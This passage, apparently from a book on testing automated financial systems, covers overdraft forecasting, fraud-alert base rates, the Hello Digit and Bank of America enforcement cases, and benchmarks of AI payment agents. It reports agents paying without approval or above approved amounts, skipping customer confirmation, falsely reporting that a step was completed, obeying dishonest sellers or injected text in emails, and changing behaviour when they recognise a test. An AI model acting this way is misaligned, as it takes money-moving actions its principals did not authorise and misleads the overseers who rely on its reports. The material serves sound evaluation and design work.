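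Developers can train a model to forecast the low end of the distribution directly, using a loss of (1 − ε) for each dollar the forecast is too high and ε for each dollar it is too low. With ε at 0.1%, a dollar too high adds 999 times as much loss as a dollar too low. The forecast with the smallest average loss is then the amount that the lowest balance falls below in 0.1% of cases.

It is hard to find enough examples of bad months. Three years of monthly wages contain only 36 paydays, so the service has to learn about rare events from other customers. This works least well for people whose incomes vary. Financial Health Network's *Building Consumer Savings with Fintech Innovations 2022* (2022) notes that people with volatile incomes find it hard to predict for themselves how much they can save.

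Suppose the customer's employer pays three days late once in 100 months, and the data behind the simulations includes no such month. In a late month, she spends another $75 and a $250 insurance payment leaves her account on the 30th, before her wages arrive. Her balance falls to about $25 instead of $350, and the $30 transfer overdraws the account a little more than half the time. Her true risk is therefore about 0.6% per transfer, six times the limit. The late month adds only about $3 to the average forecast error, so the developers would probably not notice the problem from that average.

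Small risks per transfer also add up over a year. If each transfer has a 0.1% chance of causing an overdraft, a customer with 100 independent transfers a year has a 9.5% chance of at least one overdraft (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A service with 100,000 such customers would cause about 10,000 overdrafts a year and affect about 9,500 people. To affect only 1% of customers a year, it would have to reduce the risk per transfer to 0.01%. As with the invoices, showing that the risk is that low takes about 30,000 error-free cases.

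Real transfers are not independent. A customer with irregular shifts may be overdrawn five times in a year, while one with a steady salary may never be overdrawn. The service causes as many overdrafts as it would if transfers were independent, but they affect fewer people, who are probably the least able to pay the fees.

### The Hello Digit case

Hello Digit, a San Francisco company, launched an automatic savings service in 2015. According to American Banker's *No Thinking Required*, customers linked their current accounts, and the company's algorithm analysed their paychecks and bills and every few days moved an amount it calculated they could afford into savings. The company later charged $5 a month.

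The company told customers that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee", promising to refund any overdraft fee the tool caused. On 10 August 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced an order against the company for deceiving its customers. The CFPB found that the transfers routinely caused overdrafts, that customers complained about them daily, and that the company had received nearly 70,000 refund requests since 2017. The order required the company to pay the refunds it had wrongly refused and a penalty of $2.7 million.

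*CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company* (Goodman and Tilley, 2022) reports the CFPB's allegation that the company knew its algorithm sometimes relied on stale or inaccurate information. If the data show yesterday's balance, for example, the algorithm may move money that the customer spent this morning. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor also reports a finding that the company knew from the beginning that its algorithm could not precisely predict a suitable amount. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

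The refund policy made the errors worse for the customers they hurt most. NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action*, written for US credit unions, reports that the company reimbursed each user for no more than two overdrafts and refused to reimburse users who had disconnected their bank account or cancelled the service because of an overdraft. An unlimited guarantee would have given the company a financial reason to move less money from accounts it kept overdrawing, but under the limit it paid nothing for a user's third overdraft or any later one.

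These figures do not give an error rate per transfer, because they do not include the number of transfers. The 70,000 requests are also not a count of the overdrafts the service caused, since some customers will have paid the fee without complaining and others may have blamed the service for overdrafts it did not cause.

Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022) reports the company's own estimate that the service caused overdrafts for around 1% to 2% of users. This is the best available figure, but neither Vixio nor Goodman and Tilley give the period it covers, and the risk per transfer depends on that period. If we assume that the service made a transfer every three days and that overdrafts were independent, 1% to 2% of users having an overdraft in a year implies a risk of 0.008% to 0.017% per transfer. If the estimate covers a month, the risk was 0.1% to 0.2% per transfer, and 11% to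 22% of users would have had an overdraft within a year.

The sums of money aren't a good measure of the error rate either. The penalty also covered the company's broken promise about interest on savings, which was unrelated to the forecasts. The CFPB's case summary, *Hello Digit, LLC*, puts the refunds still owed at no less than $68,145. That would cover about 2,270 fees of $30, or 3% of the number of requests. The company may have already paid most valid requests, or many of the requests may have concerned overdrafts with other causes.

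An overdraft count also leaves out customers who noticed the problem in time and took their money back. The NZ Herald reported that 70% of Digit's users withdrew 80% of their savings every 90 days, mainly to pay bills, cover short-term needs, repay debt or travel. Some were buying what they had saved for, but others evidently had not had a surplus for long.

### Replaying past days

A company can test such a system on past records before letting it move anyone's money. The test runs as follows for each customer and each past day.

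1. Give the system only the data it would have had that morning. If a card purchase took two days to reach the company's records, the system must not see it until then, even if the bank later dated it correctly.
2. Let the system choose a transfer, and subtract that amount from the account on the day the money would actually have left.
3. Follow the real transactions until the next income and record whether the balance goes below zero. Count separately the accounts that would have been overdrawn without the transfer.
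4. Carry the lower balance forward to the next day and repeat.

Step 4 is easy to leave out. If the customer's lowest balance would have been $250, a $30 transfer looks safe on each of ten days, but together the ten transfers take $300 and overdraw the account. The company also has to include customers who have since left. Many Digit users who disconnected did so because of an overdraft, so replaying only current customers' records would miss some of the worst cases.

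The test results should include the number of overdrafts per transfer, the share of customers affected in a year and the fees they would have paid. They should also include how much the system saved for customers, because a system can avoid causing overdrafts by never moving money.

Late wages and unusual bills are rare in ordinary records, so the company should report separately on the months when they occur. Suppose the system overdraws 0.05% of accounts in ordinary months and 20% of accounts in months with late wages. If wages are late in 1% of months, the overall rate is 0.25%, and four fifths of the overdrafts happen in that 1%. If wages are late twice as often the following year, the overall rate rises to 0.45%, although neither the customers' spending nor the model has changed.

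Where real examples are too few, the company can edit the records. It can delay the wages by one, three or five days, add a $400 car repair, bring the annual insurance bill forward by a week, or cut off the balance data over a holiday weekend. The company can then see how the system responds to each event, but it has to estimate from other data how often such events happen.

One event can affect many customers at once. For example, if a payroll provider's computers fail on the 28th, thousands of wages will be late. A replay of 100,000 customers over one year includes only 12 month-ends on which this could have happened, so it provides little evidence about such failures, even with that many customers. The company should test on several years of data and keep whole months out of the training data.

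A replay also assumes that customers would have spent the same amounts if the transfer had taken place. It can be too pessimistic, because customers who see a lower balance may put off purchases, or too optimistic, because customers who rely on the savings service to detect problems may check their accounts less often.

Ordinary code can reduce the remaining risk by blocking transfers when the balance data are more than a day old or expected wages have not arrived, always leaving a minimum balance, and returning recent savings if the account runs low. The returned money has to arrive before the next bill, so a slow bank transfer may not help.

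### Why most fraud alerts are wrong

Fraudulent payments are much rarer than overdrafts. Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments in a month and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. Suppose also that its fraud screen catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
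| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, or about 8%, are correct, so the screen stops about 11 honest payments for each fraudulent one. This happens because the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent, is low. Honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest payments produces more false alerts than there are fraudulent payments.

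Catching more fraud hardly raises the share of alerts that are correct. A screen that caught all 1,000 fraudulent payments and still flagged 1% of the honest ones would be right in 9% of its alerts. Flagging fewer honest payments helps far more. If the bank raises the threshold until the screen catches 60% of the fraud and flags 0.05% of the honest payments, it gets 600 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, but 300 more fraudulent payments go through than at the original threshold.

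Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a screen that never flags anything would classify 99.9% of payments correctly, compared with 98.99% for the first screen.

The mix of fraudulent and honest payments in the test data matters just as much. If a developer tests the first screen on 1,000 of each, it will flag 900 fraudulent payments and 10 honest ones, and the developer can truthfully report that 99% of its alerts were right. At the bank, where fraud is much rarer, 8% of its alerts would be right. AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two groups, has the same limitation because it does not depend on the base rate. A buyer should therefore ask what share of honest payments the screen flags, and use its own fraud rate to calculate what share of alerts would be right.

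Results also vary widely between payment datasets, as in the fraud-screening study mentioned earlier, so a bank has to test its screen on its own customers' payments. But it may never learn which of the payments it refused were legitimate.

Wrong alerts add up for a customer in the same way as overdrafts. Someone who makes 300 payments a year would have a 95% chance of at least one wrong alert if the alerts were independent. The screen would also flag about 100 of the firm's 10,000 supplier payments a month, and some of those suppliers would be paid late even though the firm's own system made no mistake.

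### What a wrong hold costs

Whether an 8% success rate is good enough depends on what the bank does with the alert. Suppose each fraudulent payment would cause a $1,000 loss, so the screen prevents $900,000 in losses a month. If the bank only messages customers to confirm the payment, each wrong alert may cost an honest customer about $2 in time and annoyance. The 9,990 wrong alerts then cost about $20,000 a month, so the screen is well worth having.

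Now suppose that, with the same model and threshold, an alert freezes the account for three weeks and costs an honest customer $500 in late fees and other losses. The wrong alerts then cost about $5 million, more than five times the fraud that the system's alerts prevent.

The bank can calculate a threshold for each action. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, F the loss from letting a fraudulent payment through and H the harm from stopping an honest one. Ignoring the cost of staff, stopping the payment is worthwhile when

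pF > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(F + H).

When F is $1,000, a confirmation message is worthwhile if p is above 0.2%, but a three-week freeze is worthwhile only if p is above 33%. Alerts from the first screen have an average p of about 8%, which is high enough to justify the message but not the freeze. H, like L earlier, must include the customer's losses.

H also depends on how quickly staff can handle alerts. At five minutes each, 10,890 alerts take about 900 hours a month, or six people working full time. If the bank has staff for only 5,000 alerts a month, the backlog grows by nearly 6,000 a month and new holds last longer and longer. A hold that would be harmless for an hour can then become a freeze that nobody decided to impose.

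### The Bank of America fraud filter

Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment benefits on prepaid cards. When the pandemic began in 2020, millions of people lost their jobs, and fraud increased. CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes thieves who used the cards of people entitled to benefits, and criminals who obtained cards of their own and falsely reported thefts to get more money.

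Banks have to investigate reports of unauthorised transactions. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), Bank of America's staff used to do this by comparing the location of the transaction with the customer's home and habits, looking at footage from cash machines, or contacting the cardholder. After a surge of reports in the summer of 2020, the bank replaced this work with an automated filter. From 28 September 2020, if a report met any one of three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred. It refused the claim and, in most cases, froze the account.

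The filter therefore froze the accounts of people who had reported a theft. They could not withdraw benefits they had already received, and the bank would not accept new payments into their accounts. Customers went without their benefits for weeks and sometimes months. Some were charged late fees or missed phone and utility bills, and others faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car.

In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that it could not establish fraud without reviewing individual accounts in detail, but called such reviews unmanageable at the volume it faced. The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject some genuine claims.

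The filter wrongly refused about 188,000 reports before 8 June 2021, when the bank stopped relying on it alone. The bank also ran the filter on old cases and, in California, reversed more than 11,000 refunds it had granted after investigating the claims.

Customers in California had particular trouble getting a freeze lifted. The bank did not mention the freeze in its refusal letters, and it generally required customers to prove their identity again through the state's employment department, which answered and resolved only 1% of its calls in August 2020. From 18 March 2021, the bank blocked the cards instead of freezing the accounts. The filter kept making the same mistakes, but customers could now correct them more quickly by verifying their identity with the bank, and then use the card again.

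The filter's false-alert rate can't be calculated from the order, which doesn't give the total number of reports flagged. If the filter flagged 400,000 reports, about 47% of those flags were wrong; if it flagged 940,000, 20% were. Either rate would be much lower than the 92% in the example above. Fraud is far more common among theft reports made during a wave of false claims than among ordinary payments, so a filter can be right more often when it checks those reports. It can still do great harm if each wrong decision takes away someone's only income.

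The CFPB's announcement describes the filter as a simple set of flags, which sounds more like a fixed rule than a model trained on past cases, so the case doesn't show that machine learning failed. A better model might have made fewer mistakes, but its mistakes would have had the same consequences unless the bank had also changed what happened after an alert.

The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million and estimated that customers would receive hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered a separate $125 million penalty. It also required compensation for wrongly frozen or blocked accounts (OCC, 2022). The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings. The CFPB's order prohibits the bank from refusing a theft report or freezing one of these accounts solely because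 of an automated filter.

U.S. Bank faced a case similar to Bank of America's over unemployment cards. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* reports that it agreed in December 2023 to return $5.7 million to customers and pay a $15 million penalty. The CFPB (2025) terminated the U.S. Bank order after the bank had paid both amounts. The OCC terminated its Bank of America order in 2026, according to Hill's *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026).

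### Designing a hold that can be undone

A bank can limit the harm from false fraud alerts without making its screening more accurate. It can hold only the suspicious payment and leave the rest of the account open, so that wages still arrive and rent is still paid. It can immediately tell customers what it has stopped and how to release it, using a channel where someone will answer them. Fraudsters will try to use the same channel, so the bank has to require proof of identity that a thief with the card does not have.

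The bank can also set a time limit on holds, after which a person must either release the payment or record a reason for keeping it. If the bank expects more alerts than its staff can handle in that time, it should raise the alert threshold or use a milder action before a backlog forms. Customers may have a legal right to contest the decision, but this is little help when the held payment is rent due the next day.

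The average length of a hold can hide the longest holds, which matter most. If 9,900 wrong holds last an hour and 90 last 60 days, the average is about 14 hours. The bank should therefore report how many honest customers waited more than a day, a week and a month, and how much money each group was waiting for.

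## Testing AI agents that make payments

The invoice system and the savings service follow steps that programmers fixed in advance, and the model supplies only a reading or a forecast. A payment agent chooses its own steps. Suppose the firm gives an agent access to its mailbox, supplier list and bank connection, and asks it to pay the box supplier. The agent might check the order, look for an earlier payment and ask a clerk about a missing delivery note before it pays, or it might pay straight away.

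### What an agent adds to the risk

Each step an agent takes is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 99.5% of the time, independently, it completes 95.1% of its tasks correctly (0.995¹⁰). The real figure could be higher, because agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, or lower, because one misunderstanding can make every later step wrong.

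An agent also acts on text that other people wrote. If it reads "our records show this invoice is still unpaid" in a supplier's email, it may pay the invoice again. A document-reading model only fills in fields, so a dishonest invoice can at worst put wrong values in them.

The same request can also lead to different actions on different days. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs can diverge early and end in different payments. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines ambiguous instructions and plans that vary from run to run as other possible causes. "Pay the box supplier's invoice" is ambiguous if the supplier has two unpaid invoices, and the agent may pick different ones in different runs. One successful test therefore shows less about an agent than about ordinary code, which does the same thing each time.

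### Buying from dishonest sellers

*Agent Money Benchmark*, the November 2026 study behind the repeat-charge figures mentioned earlier, gave 12 models a wallet and asked them to buy financial data from simulated sellers. Each model attempted 80 payment tasks with a small budget, and the payments were real transfers of a dollar stablecoin. An agent passed a task if ordinary code confirmed that it had found the right answer, avoided improper payments and submitted a correct expense report.

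Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those contained at least one payment or budget error. The agents succeeded in 93.8% of the runs that mainly tested budgeting and 85.2% of those that tested calculation and accounting, but only 65.7% of the adversarial runs, which involved dishonest sellers. These figures are averages across models, and results differed widely from one model to another.

| Model | All 80 tasks passed | Budget tasks passed | Adversarial tasks passed | Tasks with a payment or budget error |
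|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.5% | 100% | 96.2% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0% | 100% | 76.9% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.5% | 100% | 26.9% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 85.2% | 34.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45.0% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 32.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task, but when it received nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, it paid all nine. A test with honest sellers would not have revealed this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, refused all nine requests, so a firm can't assume that one model is safe because a related model did well.

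In one task, both models had made 12 purchases at $0.001 each when a seller demanded a second payment for a data sheet. Sonnet paid another $0.001 and failed the task. Opus bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010 and passed, although it spent $0.009 more than Sonnet. The study counts any duplicate payment as a failure, whatever the alternative costs. A client who cared only about the total would have preferred Sonnet's choice here, but paying a $500 invoice twice would be an expensive mistake.

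Simple checks in code could prevent many of these failures. A duplicate payment or a payment above the listed price was the main failure in 110 of the 175 failed runs. If duplicate checks and price limits had stopped these payments, and nothing else had gone wrong in those runs, the failure rate would have fallen from 18.2% to 6.8%.

GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. With no errors in 80 tasks, the formula used for the invoice tests gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. At the firm, a 3.7% error rate would mean 370 wrong payments a month. Gemini and Fable each accepted one wrong delivery, which the researchers recorded as a successful scam but not as a payment error. If it counts as an error, the bound for those two models rises to 5.8%. Astra passed all the adversarial tasks,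 but there were only 26, so its failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 10.9%. These are the best results among 12 models, so luck may have raised them.

Even these bounds apply only to tasks like the ones in the study. The sellers were simulated, the purchases cost a few cents at most, and the agents were buying data rather than paying supplier invoices. Each model attempted each task once, so the study did not measure how often a model would fail the same task over repeated attempts. BlockRun, whose researchers wrote the study, operates the gateway they used to run the models, so it has an interest in people giving agents money to spend.

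### Text that tries to direct the agent

Most of the sellers' tricks in that study would also work on a careless clerk, but agents have a further weakness. A language model receives the firm's instructions and a supplier's email as one body of text, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. A counterparty can therefore put text in an email, invoice or web page that the agent treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A clerk who opens the same document may not notice anything unusual.

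As with forged invoices, a fraudster can keep trying different wordings until one works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. The fraudster can then reuse the successful wording on other firms that use the same agent.

The firm should therefore assume that some attempts will succeed and limit what the agent can do when that happens. The approved-payee list, caps and duplicate checks described earlier help, as long as the agent can't change the list or the caps.

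### Succeeding every time

If an agent pays the box supplier's monthly invoice correctly 99% of the time, and the months are independent, it gets all 12 invoices right in 88.6% of years (0.99¹²). With 1,000 such suppliers, about 114 would receive at least one wrong payment during the year. Researchers measure this reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task.

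To estimate the score, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for two attempts is 54%. For four attempts it is 21%, and for eight it is zero. The tester then averages over all tasks.

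Agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that always passes half of its tasks and always fails the rest has a success rate of 50% and a pass^8 of 50%. If another agent has a 50% chance of passing any task on each attempt, its success rate is also 50%, but its pass^8 is only 0.4%. The firm could use the first agent more safely, because a test would show which invoices it can't handle and the firm could send those to a clerk, whereas the second agent could fail on any invoice.

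*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) found both patterns among current models. The test has 50 tasks, such as settling a loan or dividing money among partners, set in two simulated banks. In half of the tasks, a simulated employee answers questions, grants approvals and changes instructions during the task. Four models attempted every task eight times, and an attempt counted as a success only if it met every scored requirement. The results below are for the 25 tasks with the simulated employee.

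| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times | Chance that two attempts both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 18 | 2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 | 5 | 36.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 19 | 1 | 20.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 | 0 | 16.0% |

Grok passed the most tasks at least once, but it never passed any task all eight times. Sol passed fewer tasks but was much more consistent on them. The differences in the models' success rates were too small to rule out chance, and someone who tried each task only once might conclude that the models were about equally good.

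### Correct totals and wrong payments

The success rates above are not payment error rates, because an attempt could also fail if the agent deleted an old note from a record or left out a required message. But in some failed attempts the agent did misdirect money, and a simple check would have missed several of these errors.

In one task, the agent had to divide a partnership's assets among three partners with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The assets were $40,000 in cash, $19,000 in securities and an unpaid debt of $275. The first partner's share was 40% of $59,275, or $23,710. She had already received $7,000 in securities and the $275 debt, so she was due $16,435 in cash. In 15 of 32 attempts, the agent left the debt out of the calculation and paid her $16,600. The other two partners then received $96.25 and $68.75 too little. The payments still added up to $40,000, so comparing the total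 with the bank balance would not have revealed the error.

In another task, a customer was due two refunds, from which the bank could deduct its processing fees. All four models deducted the fees when they calculated the refunds and then charged them again as separate transactions. They did this in 27 of 32 attempts, and in 23 of those the customer ended up $344.20 short. Because each transaction looked reasonable by itself, the error appeared only when someone added the transactions together.

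Agents also paid without permission. Rupawalla examined nine tasks in which the agent needed approval for a particular amount. In 41 of the 255 attempts that made a payment, the payment did not match an approval. Of these payments, 31 had no approval, five exceeded the approved amount, and five were $20.47 below it. In one attempt, Gemini paid $51,800 after reading that its request to pay that amount was still pending. It had approval for only $43,650. Grok made no unapproved or mismatched payments in 67 attempts, although its overall success rate on the multi-turn tasks was no better than Gemini's.

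Agents sometimes make assumptions when their instructions are incomplete. In one task, a customer had sold a truck and wanted to keep part of the money for wages, but had not said how much. In one attempt, Grok noted that the amount was missing, put all $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account, and offered to change this later. In another attempt, the agent asked first and learned that the customer wanted to keep $6,000. Under the scoring rules, an agent that guesses $6,000 without asking also fails, because a correct guess doesn't show that it will ask next time.

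An agent's report is a poor record of what it has done. In the same task, the bank had to release its claim on the truck after the customer repaid the loan. One agent told the customer that the bank had released the claim, when the agent had only sent the request. Opus moved the money correctly in all eight attempts but described the claim's status correctly in only four. At the firm, an agent might report an invoice as paid when the bank has only received the instruction, and a clerk who relies on the report would stop looking for a problem.

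These results have weaknesses. Grok played the simulated employee in every test, and the two language models that graded the answers were among the four tested. Language models, including some of those tested, also helped write the tasks. The two graders agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in about 98% of attempts, but they could both make the same mistakes. Rupawalla keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

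*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4% on grading criteria written by accountants.

AI agents fail at some tasks partly because they don't know the organization's own rules. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes 97 simulated banking conversations in which the agent does not receive the bank's policies in advance. In published results, the best models succeeded in about 25% of the conversations on a single attempt. When testers put the relevant documents directly in the model's instructions, the best success rate rose only to about 40%. Giving an agent the firm's payment rules therefore helps, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will apply them.

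### When the outcome is right but a step is missing

An agent can also break the rules and still leave the right entry in the database. For example, US rules on electronic payments let a bank require written confirmation when a customer reports an error by phone, but the bank must say so during the call and give an address for the letter. Two agents may file identical disputes, but if one doesn't mention the letter, its customer may not send it.

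*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored outcomes and procedures separately in 120 simulated customer-service tasks, 20 of them in banking. Across seven models, 94.3% of the banking runs (132 of 140) reached the right outcome, but only 5.7% (8 of 140) also followed the required procedure. A language model judged whether the agents had said everything they should. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 95% of the failures recorded by the grading system, so the low figure is probably not due to overly strict grading. However, the researchers had used the same runs to develop the judge. A failure also means that an agent broke the test's rules, not necessarily the law.

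Customer confirmation is the most important such step in a payment. In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) tested how often agents skip it. They used an improved version of the card-payment system described earlier, in which several language-model agents pass a request to one another. They ran 18 models on 1,000 requests five times each, or 90,000 runs in total. A quarter of the requests asked for a payment.

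In a correct payment, control passes between agents ten times. Partway through, it returns to the agent that talks to the customer, and the customer has to confirm the payment. With ten of the 18 models, some runs skipped this step, typically after a direct request such as "Process my payment". The system seems to have treated the request as confirmation. These runs usually completed the payment correctly, so the ordinary success rate did not reveal the problem.

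To detect skipped steps, Huang and colleagues compare the handoffs that occurred with those that should have occurred.

1. Recall is the share of expected handoffs that took place. The shortcut leaves out the handoff to the customer-facing agent and the one back, so 8 of the 10 expected handoffs remain and recall is 80%.
2. Precision is the share of actual handoffs that were expected. All eight were, so precision is 100%.
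3. The score is 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision). Here it is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8, or 88.9%.

The score drops when an agent skips the customer's confirmation, but averaging over many runs makes the problem look smaller than it is. A payment that the customer never confirmed still scores 88.9%, so a few of them barely change the average. GPT-4.1, an older model, completed every payment and averaged 99.96%. Since each unconfirmed payment lowers one run's score by 11.1 points, that average implies four or five of them among its 1,250 payment runs. Qwen2.5 32B had just one. Firms should therefore separately report how many runs skipped a required step.

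Two of the ten models skipped the step, but very rarely. The other eight never skipped it in 1,250 runs, though they still could. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound on their rate of skipping it would be 0.24%. But the runs were five repeats of 250 requests, so in the extreme case where repeats always give the same result, the bound is 1.2%.

### Keeping payment data out of the model's hands

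A firm can prevent some of these errors through the system's design instead of relying on the model's behaviour. In HMASP, a system by Chua and colleagues, language-model agents decide only which task the customer wants. One agent talks to the customer and passes the request to a supervisor for either cards or payments. The supervisor passes it to a routing agent, which starts a workflow made of ordinary functions. Another agent then summarises the result for the customer.

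The workflow pauses to ask the customer for card details and stores them in variables. If the customer's answer fails a check, the workflow ends without completing the task. The system keeps separate stores for conversation, card tasks and payments. Each part can read only its own store and a few shared values, such as the user's ID and the card's ID.

The firm could use the same design for invoices. The agent would send the command "pay invoice INV-1041" without giving an account number or an amount. The code would find the approved record, take the account from the supplier list and the amount from the record, and make the payment. The agent could still choose the wrong invoice, but it could not mistype a digit or redirect the money to an account it had read in an email.

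Fixed rules can also restrict the agent's choices. Huang and colleagues added a rule that blocks the route to payment review when the shopping cart is empty, and others that recognise common requests about saved cards. After they also rewrote the agents' instructions, the success rate on payment requests rose from 4.0% to 93.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.2% to 94.7% for Magistral 24B. The weak results in the first test were therefore largely due to the system's design. But the second test used the same 1,000 requests as the first, so the improvement on new requests could be smaller.

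None of these changes forces the system to obtain a confirmation, and Huang and colleagues leave that requirement for future work. A firm can enforce it by allowing the payment function to run only if a confirmation for that payee and amount is on record. The customer-service test by Yu and colleagues normally works this way. The agent prepares a draft, and the software submits it only after the customer confirms the important fields.

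They also tested GPT-5.4 with the ability to submit the request itself. The share of tasks with both the right outcome and the right procedure fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Nearly all of this drop came from checks on the submission itself, such as whether the agent had submitted without authority. Excluding those checks, the figures were 20.8% and 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Code that controls the last step therefore guarantees that step, but it doesn't make the agent more careful about the rest of the procedure.

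### What a signed mandate proves

When an agent buys from another company, the seller also needs evidence that the customer approved the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), developed by Google, provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The FIDO Alliance is now developing specifications for agent payments based on AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard.

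If the firm's agent orders cartons while an employee is present, the procedure in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is roughly as follows.

1. The seller sends the agent a signed checkout, which lists the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the seller and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout. If anyone changes the price or an item, the hash no longer matches.
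3. A trusted screen, which may not use a language model, shows the employee the purchase. If the employee approves, the mandates receive a digital signature.
4. The company that holds the firm's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase. The seller checks that the hash in the checkout mandate matches the checkout it sent.
5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

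If nobody will be present when the agent makes the purchase, the employee approves limits in advance in a mandate. The mandate might allow one purchase of cartons from a named supplier for at most $500 before Friday. It also names the agent's digital key, so no other agent can use the mandate. When the agent finds suitable cartons, it signs the specific purchase itself, and the companies that receive the mandates check that the purchase is within the limits.

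A valid mandate shows that the holder of a trusted key approved its contents, that nobody has changed them since, and that the purchase meets any limits set in advance. In a dispute over a seller charging $600 for a $500 order, the signed checkout shows the agreed price. If the firm denies approving the order, the seller can produce the mandate.

The mandate does not prove that the purchase is what the firm wanted. Suppose a misleading product description persuades the agent to buy thin, unsuitable cartons for $499. The price is below the limit, the hash matches and every signature is valid. The problem is the same as with the forged invoice that the model reads perfectly. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) reached the same general conclusion in *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of version 0.2 of the protocol. The signatures protect the transaction once someone has signed it, but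 not the information that shaped it beforehand. They tested this on their own installation because no complete public deployment of the protocol was available.

Narrow limits reduce the problem. A mandate that specifies double-wall cartons of a certain size leaves less room for a bad purchase than one that allows "packaging". The protocol also recommends the shortest practical expiry time. But if the employee sets the wrong limits, the checks will enforce them.

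Mandates would not yet cover most of the firm's payments, because the firm pays its suppliers by bank transfer. The first version of AP2 supports cards, and support for bank transfers is planned for later. The protocol also does not specify how banks and sellers should use the mandates to settle a dispute.

### A test for the firm's own agent

Published tests can help a firm choose which models to try, but the firm also needs to test its agent with its own rules and permissions. It can use a copy of its accounting system connected to a simulated bank. Besides ordinary invoices, the tasks should include an invoice with no order number, an approval that is still pending, an amount that changes during the task, and a supplier who asks for payment twice.

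After each run, code should check the payee, amount and date of every payment, not just the total. It should confirm that a valid approval for the amount came before each payment, and compare the agent's report with the simulated bank's records. It should also count the cases in which the agent stopped without paying an invoice that was due. The firm should report results for honest and dishonest suppliers separately.

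The firm then has to decide how often to repeat each task. If the agent makes no errors on 1,000 different tasks, each run once, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.3%, assuming the tasks are independent and typical of the firm's invoices. If the firm instead runs 100 tasks ten times each, again with no errors, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent ones and the bound is 1.6%. But without repeats, the firm can't tell an agent that always fails on certain invoices from one that occasionally fails on all of them. It could run most tasks once and repeat a smaller group that includes the largest payments and the most difficult cases.

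Clearer instructions may improve the results. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) compared loose and detailed versions of the same 12 office tasks. The agents generally did better when the instructions specified details such as the file location and answer format. They had more trouble with finding files and delivering results than with arithmetic. An agent with new instructions needs a new test on different tasks, as a corrected invoice model does.

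An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In an early run of Bank-World, Gemini considered refunding $204 in one payment, but made two payments of $121 and $83 after reasoning that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". Either way was correct, so the customer lost nothing. In other early runs, agents raised the possibility that a document was a trap. Rupawalla removed some of the obvious clues. An agent that is careful because a document looks like a trap may be less careful with a real invoice. A firm can make its tests more realistic by using past invoices and emails instead of invented ones.

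## Checking that human review catches errors

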